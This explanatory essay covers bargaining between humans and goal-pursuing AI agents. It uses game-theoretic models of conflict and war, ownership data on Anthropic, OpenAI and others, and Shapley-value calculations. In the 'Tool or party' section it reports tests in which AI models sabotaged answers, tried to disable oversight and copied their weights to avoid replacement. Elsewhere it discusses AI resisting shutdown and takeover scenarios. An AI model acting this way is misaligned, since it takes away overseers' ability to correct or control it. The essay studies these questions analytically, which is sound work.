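# Human owners of AI agents and the division of humanity's bargaining side

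## Who are the parties when humans bargain with AI agents?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision. Firms already sell the work of such systems. Legal scholars and philosophers have begun to ask what happens if the systems become so capable, and so independent in their aims, that humans have to bargain with them over computing power, the income from their work, or whether humans may switch them off. It is unclear whether humans would bargain as one party, although discussions of this question often describe only two parties, humanity and AI. AI agents have owners, and a firm that runs a profitable agent gains when the agent does well, as do the firm's investors and perhaps the state that taxes it or buys from it. Other people may gain much less, or lose their jobs.

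### How a bargain works

Two parties have something to bargain over when they can do better together than apart. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if the talks fail, and the gain from agreement is what the deal produces beyond the sum of the two disagreement points. Suppose a human side and an AI side can produce 100 units of income together, while the humans alone would produce 30 and the AI alone 10. The gain is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. The usual starting assumption is that the parties split the gain equally, though they don't have to. An equal split gives the humans 30 + 30 = 60 and the AI 10 + 30 = 40.

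The split depends heavily on the disagreement points. If the AI finds a way to produce 30 on its own, the gain shrinks to 40 and each side ends up with 50, although their joint output has not changed. If the humans can instead threaten to cut off the AI's computers, its disagreement point falls to 0, the gain rises to 70, and the humans get 65. Such a threat gives the humans leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to harm it. A party can benefit from leverage without using it if the other side believes the threat.

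With three parties there can also be coalitions, which a model with one player called "humans" leaves out. In the example, the human side could be divided into an owner, who has a legal claim on the AI agent's income or on control over it, and non-owners, who have no significant claim of either kind. If the owner and the agent could produce 80 of the 100 units by themselves, they have no reason to accept less than 80 between them, and the non-owners can get 20 at most. If the owner and the agent could produce only 20 by themselves, the non-owners could hold out for much more. Economists have rules for dividing a gain among three or more parties, such as the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join.

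### The conflict game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model humans and future AI systems as two sides with conflicting goals. They assume the AI systems roughly match humans across most of the economy. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so human attacks on an AI include shutdown, retraining and total control. Each side has reason to make its attack final, because a partial attack invites retaliation.

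| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, the humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The humans do better by attacking in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone.

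The numbers are schematic, and only their order matters. The order rests on a few assumptions: that a winner takes over resources the loser would have used, that attacking beats having to defend, and that a war waged by both sides destroys more than a one-sided strike. Salib and Goldstein grant that other games are possible, such as an assurance game, in which each side attacks only because it fears that the other will. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so the bleak result is to some degree built in. (Their way out is to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that repeated trade becomes worth more than victory.)

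The table records an attack as a move by humanity, but in the article's explanation the attack begins as one company's product decision. An AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to replace it. A system that pursues goals of any kind has reason to resist, because it cannot achieve them once it is turned off.

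### War as failed bargaining

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that most conflicts never become wars. It borrows a model from international relations in which two sides dispute a pot of resources of size 1. If they fail to agree on a split, they go to war (the disagreement point), which destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and leaves the rest to the winner. If the AI side wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the humans. With even odds and a fifth of the pot lost, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. Military strength is the leverage in this model. If the AI's chance of winning is only 30%, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44. The width of the range always equals *d*.

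In theory, then, a peaceful deal always exists, provided that the sides agree about the odds and trust each other to keep the terms. Goldstein expects problems with both conditions. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each will demand at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot. The demands add up to 1.12, so no division can satisfy both sides. He thinks such disagreement is likely because scores on AI benchmarks do not translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could win.

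Trust fails when power is shifting. If the AI's chance of winning a war is 30% now and will be 70% later, a deal that gives it a third of the pot today will not last, because the AI will later be able to insist on at least 56%. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight while the odds favour them. Goldstein adds that such a war would be hard to limit. Human armies have often stopped at a river or a shoreline, and they spare civilians partly so that the enemy will spare theirs, but AI systems may have no territory or civilians.

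### Humanity as a single player

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they simplify by modelling two players "even though there are many humans", and cite the custom in theories of war of treating a whole nation as one actor. They defend treating the AI side as one player by arguing that identical copies of one system, with the same goals and the ability to coordinate, may really behave as a single decision-maker. Their case for human unity rests on law, as they expect judges, police and even soldiers to enforce an owner's decisions by default. They also expect governments and much of the public to take the firm's side if an AI resists shutdown.

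That may well be how events would go, but people who act together under the law can still want different things. Salib and Goldstein observe that the firm keeps the benefits of a shutdown while the risks of retaliation fall mostly on everyone else. If the owner keeps the whole difference between 3,000 and 5,000 in their table when humans attack an AI that was holding back, the non-owners gain nothing from the attack. They then want to fight only if the AI does, which makes their game look more like the assurance game than the prisoner's dilemma, but the owner decides for them. The table also omits the reverse case, where an owner profits from an agent that other people want switched off. Salib and Goldstein do acknowledge that human groups are already in conflict, and that two of them could each align an AI to their own narrow interests, which would set the AI systems against each other.

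Goldstein's paper on war models humans as a single player for methodological reasons. He looks for causes at the level of nations and leaves out competition among special interests within a state, because he thinks little can be said in advance about future leaders and lobbies. That is a fair reason to leave these interests out of a forecast, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant. His own recommendations also depend on dividing the sides. He suggests building AI systems on many different designs so that they coordinate badly, and giving each a strong national identity within a human state so that it does not identify with a government of AIs. If national identity could lead an AI system to side with some humans against other AI systems, a shared income could presumably lead some humans to side with an AI system against other humans.

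Even humans with a common interest might fail to act on it. In an online discussion, *Why do they collude with each other rather than with some human group?*, one participant supposed that humans could prevent an AI takeover by credibly offering AI systems a large share of all future resources, but still put the chance that humans would do so below 50%.

Treating people as a single player is most plausible when everyone would die if humans failed to unite, because owners and non-owners of AI agents then have nearly the same disagreement point (the outcome each gets if bargaining fails). Their disagreement points differ more in a dispute over wages, taxes or computing power, so someone would have to organize owners and non-owners into a human bloc that bargains with AI agents as one party.

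### What an owner owns

Under current law an AI system is property, like other software. Salib and Goldstein write that the owner may prompt, copy, constrain, modify or destroy the system at will, and that the law restrains outsiders who interfere. All of the system's time and all the money it generates belong to the owner. The system cannot make an enforceable contract, and if it made a deal anyway, its owner could take the proceeds.

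Ownership thus bundles several rights, and they affect a bargain in different ways:

- **The right to income.** This gives its holder a stake, meaning a share of the AI agent's earnings. A person with a stake does better when the agent earns more, even if the agent earns it at the expense of other people.
- **The right to control.** Whoever holds it chooses the agent's tasks and the resources it works with, and can forbid any deal that does not benefit the owner. It decides which bargains take place.
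- **The right to sell or shut down.** This reaches the agent's own disagreement point. An agent with goals to pursue gets close to nothing if talks fail and the owner switches it off.

Different people can hold these rights. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in an AI firm receives income from its agents but cannot tell them what to do. A business that rents an agent chooses its tasks but cannot delete the underlying model. A government might order a shutdown without receiving any of the revenue. But the rights are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because control over resources can have much the same effect as a right to shut down. Salib and Goldstein point out that a firm forbidden to delete a misaligned model could still give nearly all its computers to a successor, leaving the old model with few to run on.

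### Tool or party

Whether an AI agent counts as a party depends on whose goals its behaviour serves. If it only carries out its owner's wishes, it is a tool, however clever it is, and the two parties are both human. A customer who haggles with a firm's automated sales agent is bargaining with the firm, and a worker whose job an agent can do has lost leverage against an employer.

An AI agent that pursues goals of its own is a third party, alongside its owner and the non-owners. Salib and Goldstein say a system has goals if its actions tend to bring about some states of the world over others, which does not require consciousness or feeling. They cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, two commercial AI models, learned that systems with different goals would replace them. The models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, and copied what they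 took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers. The models behaved as a separate party would in these tests, but to have leverage, an agent also needs some chance of succeeding outside a test.

For this reason, Salib and Goldstein add two conditions to conflicting goals. The system must be able to reason strategically, which includes anticipating that humans may shut it down. It must also have moderate power, which covers a wide range. Humans can reliably control a weak system whatever its goals. Salib and Goldstein's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could turn off at once. An overwhelmingly strong system has no reason to bargain, because it could defeat humans with little loss and would need nothing from them.

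An agent can be a party to a greater or lesser degree, since its goals may match its owner's in most of its work and diverge in the rest. This match is called alignment, and the term is incomplete without naming whom the agent is aligned with. An agent could serve its owner perfectly and harm everyone else, but that would be a conflict between humans in which one side has a very good tool.

One view is that ownership of AI agents divides humans. If owners and non-owners jointly refused to run or deal with AI agents, owners would lose the income from their agents, while many non-owners would lose far less. Owners therefore have a reason to abandon the refusal and, if the agents have goals of their own, to side with the agents. The opposing view is that ownership ties AI agents to humans. An owned agent has someone with money at risk watching over it, who has the legal power to redirect it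 or switch it off, backed by the courts and police. Its earnings also go to people.

Salib and Goldstein's account gives some support to both answers. In it, the owner is the first human to act against an agent that pursues its own ends, because those ends cost the firm money, but the owner also leaves most of the resulting danger to others. Much depends on the owner's income, because an owner who is paid only while the agent obeys has good reason to keep it obedient, and that reason is much weaker if the money arrives either way.

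## Who owns AI agents today, and how many people have a stake?

Several parties usually own part of a working AI agent. Suppose an insurance company uses an agent to assess claims. The agent runs on Anthropic's model Claude, and the insurer buys access through Amazon's cloud business. The insurer chooses which claims the agent sees and keeps whatever it saves in wages, but it has only a contract to use the model. Anthropic holds the weights and can retrain or withdraw the model. Amazon keeps a fee on the sale, rents chips to Anthropic, and owns part of Anthropic. If the agent runs in one of Amazon's data centres, Amazon could also physically stop it.

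Many customers buy through cloud marketplaces. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The insurer, the developer and the cloud company also have shareholders and lenders, most of whom have a claim on income but almost no say in what the agent does.

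### Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its ownership is unusually well documented. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before such a sale, describes classes of stock that separate income from votes. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry both. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, carry the same claim on profits but normally no vote. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no income. Class T stock belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and carries the right to elect most of the board.

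| Holder | Share of Anthropic's stock | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | No general vote |
| Google | 13.4% | No general vote |
| Seven co-founders | About 12.5% | 50.1% of the general vote, through the Class F share |
| Buyers in the public offering | About 8% | Part of the remaining 49.9% |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Other investors and employees | About half | Varies by class |

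The Amazon and Google figures come from the final prospectus and slightly predate the last shares sold. The figures for the founders and the public buyers are calculated from share counts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that each founder holds between 237 and 241 million of roughly 13.4 billion shares. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. The company also sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

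A general vote fills three of the seven board seats, and the founders' single share decides that vote. The trust fills the other four. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust has five trustee seats, one of them vacant at the time of the prospectus, and the sitting trustees choose new members. Seven founders and four trustees could therefore together pick the whole board. Employees also have some influence through a class of stock that votes on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left.

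As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, including those who own no shares. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty.

Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, and its current and former employees held stock options and other share awards worth about $235 billion at the offer price of $83. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, counts about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, the options were worth 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. Cameron also cites an outside estimate that 600 early staff each hold more than $100 million. The founders' holdings were worth roughly $142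 billion on the second day of trading, and the founders have made a pledge, which is not legally binding, to give away 80% of their shares.

Amazon's income right could also grow, because it holds notes that convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but a 12% ownership cap that Amazon chose not to waive currently limits how many it can convert.

### OpenAI, Alphabet and ByteDance

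OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, so there is no public table of its shareholders like Anthropic's (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its last full breakdown of ownership dates from its restructuring in October 2025, when Microsoft held about 27%, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

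Those percentages have since fallen. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon, $35 billion of it conditional, and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. If investors pay in the full $122 billion at the $852 billion valuation, the new shares make up about 14% of the company, and a 26% stake falls to roughly 22% if its holder bought none of them. A more detailed table has circulated online, with 11.75% for SoftBank and nothing for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The VC Corner reproduces the table's label, which describes it as estimated and reconstructed, so its exact percentages deserve little weight.

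The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI despite holding a minority of the stock. It can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion. Non-owners could benefit from that money through the Foundation's grants, which came to about $41 million in 2025, but they have no legal claim to it.

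Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet. They have just over half of the votes with little more than a tenth of the stock, because their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one and Class C shares none. The largest outside shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which hold the stock for millions of savers.

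ByteDance, the privately held Chinese company behind TikTok and the AI assistant Doubao, said in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60% of it, its founders 20% and its employees 20%. The institutional investors include American firms such as General Atlantic and Susquehanna, so some of the profit from a leading Chinese developer goes to Americans. The Chinese state's holding is much smaller. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries, which gave it the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

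Founders or a nonprofit thus have the decisive votes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, while most of the income goes to others. Changing how these firms run their agents would require persuading few people, but switching the agents off would take money from a much larger group.

### Suppliers and lenders

Part of that larger group owns no shares. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the October filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Zinner, writing after the November prospectus, puts all its commitments at about $900 billion. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the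 twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, so the payments due in those twelve months are about as large as a year's revenue.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the offering at $131 billion, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from selling shares. Together, that's around $250 billion, which would cover a little more than a quarter of its commitments. The suppliers are counting on future customers for the rest. If Anthropic alone failed, Google could rent the chips to another developer, but it would find few other customers for that many chips if people everywhere stopped using AI agents.

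Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money or buy its stock. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment, has offered it $42 billion in loans to help pay the rent on chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At first, Anthropic can add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Broadcom then bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and has paid for half of that.

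These contracts give suppliers some control that their non-voting shares do not. Google, for instance, can make part of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. Zinner notes that having such rights does not prove a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, a developer that paused its agents for several months might miss the targets and lose funding it needs.

Analysts at the research firm Yorkville Ives, whom Cameron quotes, expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion of capital spending on AI across the industry over the next few years. The big cloud companies once paid for data centres mostly out of profits, but now they also borrow heavily. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet raised about $32 billion in February 2026, partly through 100-year bonds. Insurers and pension funds buy much of this kind of debt, so people who have never bought a technology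 share may be lending to the companies that run AI agents.

A lender's interests differ from a shareholder's. A bond pays the same whether the borrower does well or extremely well, but the lender can lose everything if the borrower collapses. Lenders therefore have reason to oppose both a general halt to AI and a gamble with agents that might ruin the company.

### State and sovereign-fund holdings

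States hold some of these stakes directly. Verdict names MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, among the investors in OpenAI's 2026 round. In February 2026, MGX also invested in Anthropic's $30 billion round, which Singapore's sovereign fund GIC helped lead. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic. The announcements did not give the size of each fund's stake.

Holdings further up the supply chain are easier to measure. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A TSMC subsidiary also bought Anthropic shares in November. Norway's sovereign fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, so even Norwegians who own no shares themselves benefit from AI profits through their government's budget.

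### How widely the income spreads

About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, counting retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Most Americans therefore probably have a stake in AI agents, because any broad fund holds Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fund investors also own a little of Anthropic through its largest shareholders, without having chosen to.

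Most of these stakes are small. In the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts for 2025, the wealthiest 1% of US households held about half of the corporate equities and mutual fund shares that households own. The top 10% held close to 90%, and the bottom half held about 1%. Pension entitlements, which the accounts list separately, were spread more evenly among households above the middle, but the bottom half held little of those either.

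If the total value of Anthropic's stock rose by $100, Amazon's and Google's stakes would together gain $28 and the seven founders would gain about $12.50. Even if US households directly owned every share of Amazon and Alphabet, in the same proportions as they own stocks overall, the richest 1% would gain about $14 of the $28. The bottom half, more than 60 million households, would share 28 cents.

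Pensions give people less of a stake in AI firms than their size suggests. A worker with a retirement account invested in an index fund gains when AI firms prosper. But a retired teacher whose pension pays a fixed amount gets the same cheque however those firms perform, and the gain or loss falls first on the pension fund and the government or employer behind it. Fund managers usually cast the votes that come with savers' shares.

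The median American family that owned stock had about $52,000 of it in 2022. If a third of that is in companies whose value depends on AI, and those shares rise by half, the family makes a one-time gain of about $8,700. A worker earning $60,000 a year would lose more than that in two months without a job. Most shareholders therefore own too little to make up for losing a wage, and in a dispute over jobs they have more in common with non-owners than with founders.

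The income reaches even fewer people outside the United States. Foreign investors, mainly funds and wealthy households in other rich countries, hold roughly a fifth of American shares. Most people in the world own no shares. OpenAI let individuals invest in its 2026 funding round through banks, but the $3 billion or so they put in buys around a third of one percent of the company.

| Group | Income stake in AI agents | Control over AI agents |
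|---|---|---|
| Founders of developers | Very large; about $20 billion each at Anthropic | Decisive votes at Anthropic and Alphabet |
| Anthropic's trustees | None | Elect most of Anthropic's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Very large, for charitable use | Appoints and removes OpenAI's directors |
| Developers' employees | Large, though uneven | Limited votes; build and run the models |
| Cloud and chip companies | Large: shares, rent, sales, fees and interest | Few votes in developers; contract terms, and the computers themselves |
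| Lenders | Fixed interest, with heavy losses if borrowers fail | Loan terms |
| Businesses that deploy agents | Savings and sales from the agents' work | Choose the tasks; cannot change the underlying model |
| States and sovereign funds | From none to many billions of dollars | Usually few votes; states can also make law |
| Wealthiest tenth of US households | Most household-owned stock | Little individually |
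| Middle-income savers | Small, mostly through retirement accounts | Almost none; fund managers usually vote |
| Bottom half of US households and most people elsewhere | Close to none | None through ownership |

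## How does ownership change what each party gets?

Because most people own so little of the AI industry, what they get from AI agents will depend mostly on what they can bargain for as workers and customers. Ownership affects that bargain because the owner collects the agent's share, and because the owner and the agent bargain as one party instead of two. Bargaining as one party can help or hurt non-owners. The example below illustrates, with invented numbers, when it does each.

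### The example

The parties are an owner O, an AI agent A and the non-owners H, who for now act as one. O has the computers and buildings, A can do much of the work, and H supplies labour.

| Who works together | Output |
|---|---|
| Any one party alone | 0 |
| O and H | 6 |
| A and H | 0 |
| O and A | *t* |
| All three | 12 |

The 6 is what the owner's business makes with human staff and no AI. A and H make nothing together because the agent cannot run without the owner's computers. *t* is what O and A can make without anyone else. If the agent's work is worthless until people check it, repair the machines and deliver the goods, *t* is 0. If the owner can run the whole business with agents, *t* is 12. The total stays at 12, so a change in *t* affects only how the parties divide it.

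### Shares when the agent bargains for itself

Suppose first that A has goals of its own and can keep what it earns. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, calculates it through a random order of arrival. The parties arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely, and each gets the average of what it adds to the output of those already there:

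value of party *i* = average of [*v*(*P* and *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *P* is the set of parties that arrived before *i*, and *v* is the output of a set of parties working together. Three parties can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | O adds | A adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, A, H | 0 | *t* | 12 − *t* |
| O, H, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A, O, H | *t* | 0 | 12 − *t* |
| A, H, O | 12 | 0 | 0 |
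| H, O, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| H, A, O | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 30 + *t* | 12 + *t* | 30 − 2*t* |

In the top row, O comes first and produces nothing alone. A's arrival raises output to *t*, and H's arrival raises it from *t* to 12. Dividing each sum by six gives the shares:

- O gets 5 + *t*/6.
- A gets 2 + *t*/6.
- H gets 5 − *t*/3.

The shares add up to 12. When *t* rises by 1, H loses a third of a unit, and O and A each gain a sixth.

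The rule bases a party's payoff on what the others would lose without it. *Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who similarly attributed a monopolist's power to the difference between what others can get with the monopolist and what they can get without it.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of postulates, among them that identical parties get equal shares and that the parties divide the whole gain. This supports the rule as a standard of fairness, but using it as a prediction requires some reason to think that self-interested parties would agree to those shares. *Intra-firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* gives such a reason for a firm that bargains with several workers. It describes a bargaining procedure, the Rolodex Game, in which wages and profits equal the Shapley values under mild restrictions.

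The prediction is weakest when *t* is very high. O and A together get 7 + *t*/3. Once *t* passes 10.5, this is less than *t*, so they would do better to leave H out.

### Shares when the owner takes the agent's income

Now suppose O owns A, as the law currently allows, and keeps everything A earns. O and A arrive together, so there are two possible orders. The pair adds *t* if it arrives first and 12 if it arrives second, for an average of (*t* + 12)/2 = 6 + *t*/2. H adds nothing if it arrives first and 12 − *t* if it arrives second, for an average of 6 − *t*/2.

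A human bloc instead merges O and H, who bargain together against an agent that still acts for itself. They add 6 when they arrive first and 12 when they arrive second, so together they get the average of these, 9, and A gets the remaining 3. Neither share depends on *t*, because O has promised not to deal with A separately.

| | *t* = 0 | *t* = 6 | *t* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent bargains for itself** | | | |
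| O | 5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| H | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| O and H in total | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |
| **Owner takes the agent's share** | | | |
| O | 6 | 9 | 10.5 |
| H | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| O and H in total | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Human bloc against the agent** | | | |
| O and H in total | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ownership always raises the total going to humans to 12, because the agent keeps nothing. The owner always gains, by 1 + *t*/3, but non-owners gain only when *t* is below 6. Ownership raises what non-owners get from 5 to 6 at *t* = 0, but lowers it from 2 to 1.5 at *t* = 9. Humans as a whole are still 3.5 better off at *t* = 9, because the owner gains 4.

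Non-owners can gain from facing a larger opponent. When *t* is 0, O and A can each hold up the whole output, so H has to satisfy both of them. If they merge, H has only one party to satisfy. The merger reduces O and A's combined bargaining power, and their total falls from 7 to 6. The owner comes out ahead only because it takes the agent's income without paying for it. If O had to buy A's consent at a price that left A no worse off, the purchase would make sense only when *t* is above 6.

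A human bloc has the same turning point. O and H get a total of 10 − *t*/6 if they bargain separately and 9 if they unite, so uniting lowers their total by 1 at *t* = 0 and raises it by 0.5 at *t* = 9. If they share that gain or loss equally, H gets 4.5 − *t*/4 inside the bloc. Non-owners would then do best under ownership at *t* = 0, with 6, compared with 5 on their own and 4.5 in the bloc. At *t* = 9 they would do best in the bloc, with 2.25, compared with 2 on their own and 1.5 under ownership. The owner prefers ownership in every case, and at *t* = 9 would have to give up 10.5 for a share of only 9.

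### Why the threshold is the same

The coincidence follows from the orders of arrival. While O and A are separate, H arrives between them in two of the six orders, adding 6 in (O, H, A) and nothing in (A, H, O). Once O and A arrive together, those two orders disappear, and H's chance of arriving last rises from a third to a half. H loses a one-in-six chance of adding 6 and gains a one-in-six chance of adding 12 − *t*, so its share changes by (12 − *t* − 6)/6 = 1 − *t*/6.

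When O and H unite, A can no longer arrive in the middle. It loses a one-in-six chance of *t* and gains a one-in-six chance of 6, so its share also changes by 1 − *t*/6.

Under Cave's general condition for three parties, two of them gain by merging if the output of all three together, plus what each produces alone, is less than the sum of what the three possible pairs produce. In the example, that means 12 + 0 < 6 + *t* + 0, or *t* > 6. The inequality is the same whichever two parties merge.

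In *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, Segal (2003) extends the result to any number of parties and states it in terms of complementarity, which is how much more two parties add together than separately. Two parties gain by merging if the other parties reduce the pair's complementarity, and lose if the other parties increase it.

Without the agent A, O and H would each produce nothing alone and 6 together, so their complementarity is 6. With A present, O alone would add *t*, H alone would add nothing, and the two together would add 12, so their complementarity is 12 − *t*. The agent therefore reduces their complementarity if *t* is greater than 6.

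Without H, the complementarity between O and A is *t*. With H present, O alone would add 6, A alone would add nothing, and the two together would add 12, so their complementarity is 12 − 6 = 6. H therefore reduces their complementarity if *t* is more than 6.

In both calculations, complementarity changes by 6 − *t*, and the merging pair gains minus one-sixth of that, or (*t* − 6)/6. *The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) restates the theorem for larger games, where the guarantee holds only if every outsider changes the pair's complementarity in the same direction, whoever else is present.

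In an earlier draft of his paper, Segal (2000) splits a merger into two powers that match parts of ownership fairly well. Exclusion lets O stop A from working with others until O is there, and inclusion lets O bring A along whenever O arrives. In the example, the whole effect comes from inclusion, and exclusion is worth nothing because A and H cannot produce anything without O. If non-owners could run the agent on their own machines and make 2 with it, exclusion would have value to the owner, and the threshold would drop from 6 to 4. Non-owners who could use agents independently could therefore lose more from someone else's exclusive ownership.

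The threshold of 6 also has an economic meaning. It equals 12 − 6, which is what the agent adds to a business that already has people, while *t* is what the agent adds to an owner who has nobody. Below the threshold, the agent is worth more alongside people, so agents and people are complements. Above it, the agent is worth more where people are absent, so they are substitutes. If AI raised the joint output to 20 and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 14. Ownership therefore hurts non-owners in this model when agents mainly replace them, and helps when agents mainly make their work more productive. (In both cases a higher *t* lowers what non-owners get.)

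### Why uniting can weaken a side

The loss that O and H suffer from uniting below the threshold is an example of the joint-bargaining paradox, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. Suppose three people can divide a dollar only if all of them agree. Each gets a third. If two of them merge, the dollar is split between two parties, and the pair gets half, a quarter each. Cave proves that this happens in any such game with transferable money. A group of *c* people out of *n* has *c* vetoes and gets *c*/*n* of the gain if they bargain separately, but has one veto and gets only 1/(*n* − *c* + 1) if they act as one. The second share is always smaller unless the group includes everybody.

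Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find the same loss when everyone must consent, but show that joining can benefit those who join in other situations. In the example, O and H have a fallback of 6 that does not require A's consent. Uniting protects them from the threat that O will deal with A alone, and that protection is worth more than the lost veto when *t* is above 6.

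Under majority rule, those who combine have the advantage. Laver and Underhill (1982), in *The Bargaining Advantages of Combining with Others*, consider three people who divide a fixed sum by simple majority. Each can expect a third in the long run, but two who merge into a bloc have a permanent majority. So non-owners may gain much more from unity in an election than in a negotiation where the owner can refuse to sign.

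Labour unions face a similar choice. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, model a firm that must reach agreement with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organize jointly or separately. They form one union if the groups are substitutes in production and two if they are complements. Shapley values illustrate why. Let a firm and its workers produce 6:

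- **Either group can do the job alone.** The firm can play one group off against the other, and the two get only 2 in total if they bargain separately. A joint union gets 3.
- **The job takes both groups.** Each can stop production alone, so separate unions get 4 in total. A joint union still gets 3.

In the AI example, O corresponds to the firm, while A and H resemble the two groups of workers. If A bargains for itself, A and H get a combined 7 − *t*/6 when they bargain separately and 6 when they bargain together, so, like the workers, they gain from uniting once *t* exceeds 6. At *t* = 9, any two of the three parties can gain 0.5 by combining against the third, so the size of the gain alone doesn't favour a human bloc over the other two pairings. Non-owners whom an agent can replace therefore have as much reason to ally with the agent against the owner as with the owner against the agent.

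How much parties lose by uniting below the threshold also depends on the bargaining procedure. Chae and Heidhues attribute this loss, known as the Harsanyi paradox, to a lost "right to talk", since two people who merge have one voice instead of two. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) models a procedure in which a group's chance of making the proposal is proportional to its size. In the published version, Vidal-Puga (2012) finds that this removes the paradox in convex games, where a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

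Under that procedure, O and H would get their 6 plus two-thirds of the further 6 that A makes possible. They would have 10 instead of 9, and they never get more than 10 separately. The case against a human bloc at low *t* is therefore fragile, because it assumes that a bloc of humans counts for no more in the bargaining than one agent.

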